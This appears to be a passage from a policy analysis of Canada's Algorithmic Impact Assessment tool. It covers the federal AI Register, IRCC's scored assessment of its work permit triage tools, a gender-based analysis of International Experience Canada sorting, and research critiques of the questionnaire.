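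Nearly half of the 22 assessments in Kaye's count were for IRCC systems, far more than for any other department. Veterans Affairs has assessed tools for disability and mental health benefits, and the Secretariat has assessed its own hiring pilot, Knockri. Kaye gives no breakdown by level, but Level II is common. IRCC's tools for overseas visitor visas, work permits inside Canada and International Experience Canada (a youth work and travel program) were all rated Level II, as was the pay assistant. An officer still makes the final decision in all three immigration programs, although Level II does not require this.

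### Why the AI Register lists far more systems

In November 2025 the government published the AI Register, its first public list of federal AI systems (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed the whole register in *Bureaucratic Silences* and found 409 systems from 42 institutions. The register and the list of 26 assessments cover different things, so dividing 26 by 409 does not give a compliance rate.

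The Register covers AI, while the Directive covers administrative decisions. Many entries in the Register are chatbots, translation tools or legal research software that make no decisions about clients. Conversely, IRCC had to assess its work permit tools even though it states that it used no AI in them. Das and colleagues also found that 44% of the Register's systems were still in development, so their final assessments were not yet due. The Register also includes a fraud detection system at the Canada Revenue Agency, which the Directive does not cover.

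Some systems that make decisions are exempt from the AIA because they predate the requirement. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists one, the electronic travel authorization, which approves some travellers with no officer involved. IRCC also marks four tools that assign applications to officers as "not required", because it says they neither make nor recommend a decision. That may be right, but under the Secretariat's scope guide, even simple rules can be in scope if officials wrote them from their own experience, and officers wrote the rules for all four tools.

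Das and colleagues found that 86% of the Register's systems are for government employees. The Directive can still apply to these systems because it covers tools that advise an officer. The border agency's Fuzzy Search, for instance, ranks matches and flags high-risk travellers and goods, using 28 banks of personal information. Das and colleagues criticize the Register for giving almost no information about how officers review those flags.

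The Register also has gaps. Das and colleagues could not find an entry named Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that IRCC has used since 2018 to summarize visa applications. IRCC says Chinook is not AI, but its list of technologies includes a processing aid that fits the description, with an AIA "in progress".

The Register is also not an independent check on the assessments, because the Government of Canada assembled this early version from existing sources, including the AIAs themselves, access to information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. Scassa recommends in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that each entry link to any published AIA and indicate whether the system has gone through one. Readers could then see which systems lack an assessment, but they would still need to know which ones require it. Das and colleagues cite the best available figure, a count by Western University's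 Starling Centre in which 4% of 303 automated tools had a public government assessment. That percentage does not show how many of the 303 needed one.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* records a public consultation on the Register from January to March 2026, with a report on the responses due that fall.

### One immigration assessment in detail

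IRCC's assessment of its work permit tools covers one tool for recent graduates and another for people extending other permits from inside Canada. According to the Open Government Portal, IRCC released the assessment on 25 September 2023 and last modified the record in November 2024.

Both tools sort applications by complexity, using rules that staff wrote. If an application is routine, the tool records that the applicant is eligible. An officer then checks whether the person is admissible to Canada and makes the final decision. Applications that are not routine go to officers for a full review. The tools cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal.

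The Government of Canada results form, from version 0.10.0, gives these points:

| Area | Points | Maximum | Answers that earned the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 9 | 27 | Very high stakes (4); public scrutiny or litigation (3) |
| System | 0 | 0 | – |
| Algorithm | 0 | 6 | – |
| Decision | 1 | 7 | "Other", described as immigration services (1) |
| Impact | 20 | 42 | Requires judgment or discretion (4); users and developers in different parts of the department (4) |
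| Data | 22 | 44 | Personal information (4); multiple sources (4); link to other IT systems (4) |
| **Raw impact score** | **52** | **126** | |
| **Mitigation score** | **35** | **46** | |

The raw score is 52, or 41% of the maximum, which is Level II. The mitigation score is 35 points (76%), two short of the 37 needed for the 15% deduction. Ten mitigation questions earned no points, and four of those were about whether documents were public. IRCC had a process for testing data for bias, a GBA Plus of the data, a record of how it fixed data problems and a process for managing outdated data, but it had published none of them. Publishing any two would probably have earned the deduction, but the reduced score of 44.2, or 35%, would still have been Level II, so the scoring gave the department no practical reason to publish.

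Some of the risk answers are hard to reconcile. IRCC answered that the stakes of the decisions were very high, then rated all five effects, on rights, equality, health, economic interests and the environment, as "little to no impact". It was rating the tools rather than the decisions, and reasoned that the tools do no harm because they can only approve eligibility. This is partly right, but it leaves out the applicants whom the tools do not approve, who wait for an officer while others move ahead. Officers also see how the tool sorted each application. IRCC trains them not to let this influence them, and its quality checks compare officers' positive findings with the tools' own. These checks can catch a wrong approval, but they are much less useful for finding out whether the sorting makes officers harder on applicants the tools did not approve.

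Higher ratings might not have raised the level. If each step up the four-step scale adds one point, IRCC would have had to rate all four effects on people "very high" to reach 64 points, just enough for Level III.

The algorithm area earned no points, partly because IRCC answered that the algorithm was not a trade secret. IRCC also wrote that it may not disclose the rules, to protect the integrity of the immigration system. Both statements can be true, since a trade secret is a commercial matter. Withholding the rules has the same effect on an applicant as a trade secret would, but the form has no points for rules that the government itself keeps secret.

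### What lawyers learned from a supporting document

Immigration lawyers got more from the GBA Plus that IRCC published with a different assessment, its AIA for International Experience Canada. It showed them that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the tool sorts applicants. Lawyers had asked for such documents before, with little success, and Will Tao, a lawyer in Burnaby, British Columbia, told Kaye that he had never expected to see one.

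IRCC's *Gender-Based Analysis Plus* reports a test on about 21,400 applications from the 2023 season. The tool placed 33% in Tier 1, where it approves eligibility automatically, and 67% in Tier 2, where an officer assesses it. Anyone with more than six months of travel history went to Tier 2, because they may need another police certificate. Every applicant from South Korea and Taiwan, who need a medical exam first, also went to Tier 2. The tool placed 52% of Chileans in Tier 1.

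IRCC concluded that the tool had no significant disproportionate impact. It attributed the differences between nationalities to Canada's agreements with each country and to admissibility rules, "but not to the model itself". This accurately explains where the rules came from but doesn't show how the automation affects people, because a rule that once meant an extra document now also determines who gets automatic approval. IRCC expected processing times to fall in both tiers but gave no figures for either.

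IRCC also ran the tool on applications from the 2019 and 2022 seasons. Officers had approved every application that the tool would have placed in Tier 1 in 2019, and all but five of 34,232 in 2022. This is good evidence that the tool rarely approves people whom officers would refuse. Officers had also approved 81% of the Tier 2 applications in 2019 and 87% in 2022, about 66,000 people in total. IRCC took this as a sign that a later version could approve more people automatically.

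The impact level showed none of this. The lawyers learned how the sorting worked because IRCC chose to publish the analysis behind one of its answers. The analysis is incomplete because it has tables for gender, age and citizenship but none for disability or ethnicity.

### What researchers have found

Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, tested three impact assessment forms with 38 university students in an 80-minute class. The students worked in teams of three or four, playing a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of users. Each team completed version 0.10.0 of the Canadian tool, an early form from the US CIO Council (which represents federal chief information officers) or Microsoft's template. Half the teams assessed an imaginary video chatbot as a general-purpose product, and half assessed it as a tool for screening job candidates.

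Across the three forms, half of the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent for the product. Average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 out of 5. Students with the Canadian form showed the largest increase in how much responsibility they assigned to machine learning experts. Johnson and Heidari think the form's detailed mitigation section may explain this. The class was small and Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests, so the results are at most a hint that completing the form makes people think harder.

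Several students could not understand the Canadian scores, and one wanted to see which other answers would have produced a lower score. The public code makes that possible. Another student objected that the mitigation questions give points for having an in-house procedure without specifying what it should contain. In the work permit assessment, for example, IRCC earned two points for a bias testing process that outsiders cannot read.

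Students assessing the general-purpose chatbot struggled most with the Canadian form, because it requires a team to state what the system will decide. This is less of a problem for a federal department, which can answer for the particular decision it has in mind.

In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026) compared IRCC's assessment of its overseas visitor visa tool, and a peer review by the National Research Council, with what applicants wrote on Reddit. They collected 3,227 posts from five forums on Canadian immigration and closely read the about 5% that fell into the three groups of posts specifically about visitor visas.

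They criticize the questionnaire's closed questions for leaving little room for explanation, and count only nine of 65 risk questions that ask for a long answer. That total matches the current form, but the portal shows that IRCC last modified the visa record in January 2025, before the 65-question version. The work permit assessment, on version 0.10.0, has about 20 written answers among its 58 numbered risk questions. The bigger problem there was that IRCC repeated whole paragraphs from the project description to explain the low impact on rights.

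The visa assessment also lacks technical detail. Das and colleagues found little in it about which features the tool uses or how it defines complexity. They had to read the peer review to learn that the model is a decision tree, that IRCC retrains it every three months, and that refusals were rare enough in the data to require special sampling. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept the decision trees because they are easier to explain.

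The rest of the study is about transparency more broadly. Applicants on Reddit tried to work out from each other's refusals how much money in the bank was enough, and whether a US visa would speed things up. They also wrote about the consequences of waiting, such as a job offer that would expire or parents who might miss a birth. They did not discuss decision trees or audit trails. Das and colleagues argue that impact assessments neglect the harm caused by waiting. Version 0.10.0 has a question about how long the effects of a decision last, but none about how long people wait for a decision.

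The posts show that an explanation good enough for a reviewer may be of no use to an applicant. They cannot show that the tool caused any of the delays, because the writers did not know how it had sorted their applications, and people waited for visas long before IRCC automated anything.

### The Secretariat's answer to the critics

Some of these objections are as old as the tool. Research Money reported early criticism that a questionnaire might be a weak form of evaluation and that the score left room for interpretation. Self-assessment makes both problems worse because the department that wants the system also chooses the answers.

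Benoit Deshaies, one of two Secretariat officials Kaye interviewed, acknowledged that the published AIAs vary in quality but said they had improved over five years. IT departments often ran the early ones, and Deshaies suggested technical experts without a background in law or human rights may be ill-equipped to do them. The other official, Dawn Hall, said mixed teams had improved IRCC's assessments in particular. The Secretariat answers departments' questions at monthly meetings and comments on their AIAs, but departments do not have to work with it.

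This is plausible, but it is the view of two people describing their own program, and the published record supports it only in part. For the work permit tools, IRCC consulted its lawyers, its privacy office, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, academics, unions and outside immigration lawyers. Even so, the assessment repeats paragraphs, leaves rules undisclosed and names its respondent only as "Various Stakeholders at IRCC". Employment and Social Development Canada's second assessment of its benefits model had less information about possible harm than its first.

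Peer review is the better answer to the criticism that departments assess their own systems. For IRCC's *Peer review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, data scientists at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, set out to validate IRCC's AIA, the quality of the system and the safeguards, and to identify the remaining risks. The reviewers worked outside IRCC but still within the federal government.

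### Reuse outside the federal government

The tool's open licence permits reuse. Other governments can learn from the OECD's catalogue that the tool is available, but the listing is not evidence that any of them have reused it.

A tool can also resemble Canada's without reusing it. Kaye notes that the Government of Dubai and Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana have tools that also turn self-assessment into a numerical rating, but does not trace either to Canada. The US CIO Council's form is closer to Canada's. Johnson and Heidari describe both as web forms made up mostly of closed questions, with an occasional written answer, but do not say whether the council started from the Canadian questions or code.

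Unlike the Canadian form, the US form they tested had no numerical score, so it could not sort systems into levels with different requirements. It also had a question about effects on children under 18, which the Canadian form lacked.

Copying the questionnaire and its scoring would not give another government an equivalent of the Directive. Ontario has a binding directive on AI, but Scassa does not describe it as modelled on the federal one. Ontario's ministries report their AI uses and risk management to a central ministry each year, and those reports are not public. Ministries must publicly disclose their use of an AI system only if people interact with it directly or it helps make a decision about a member of the public.
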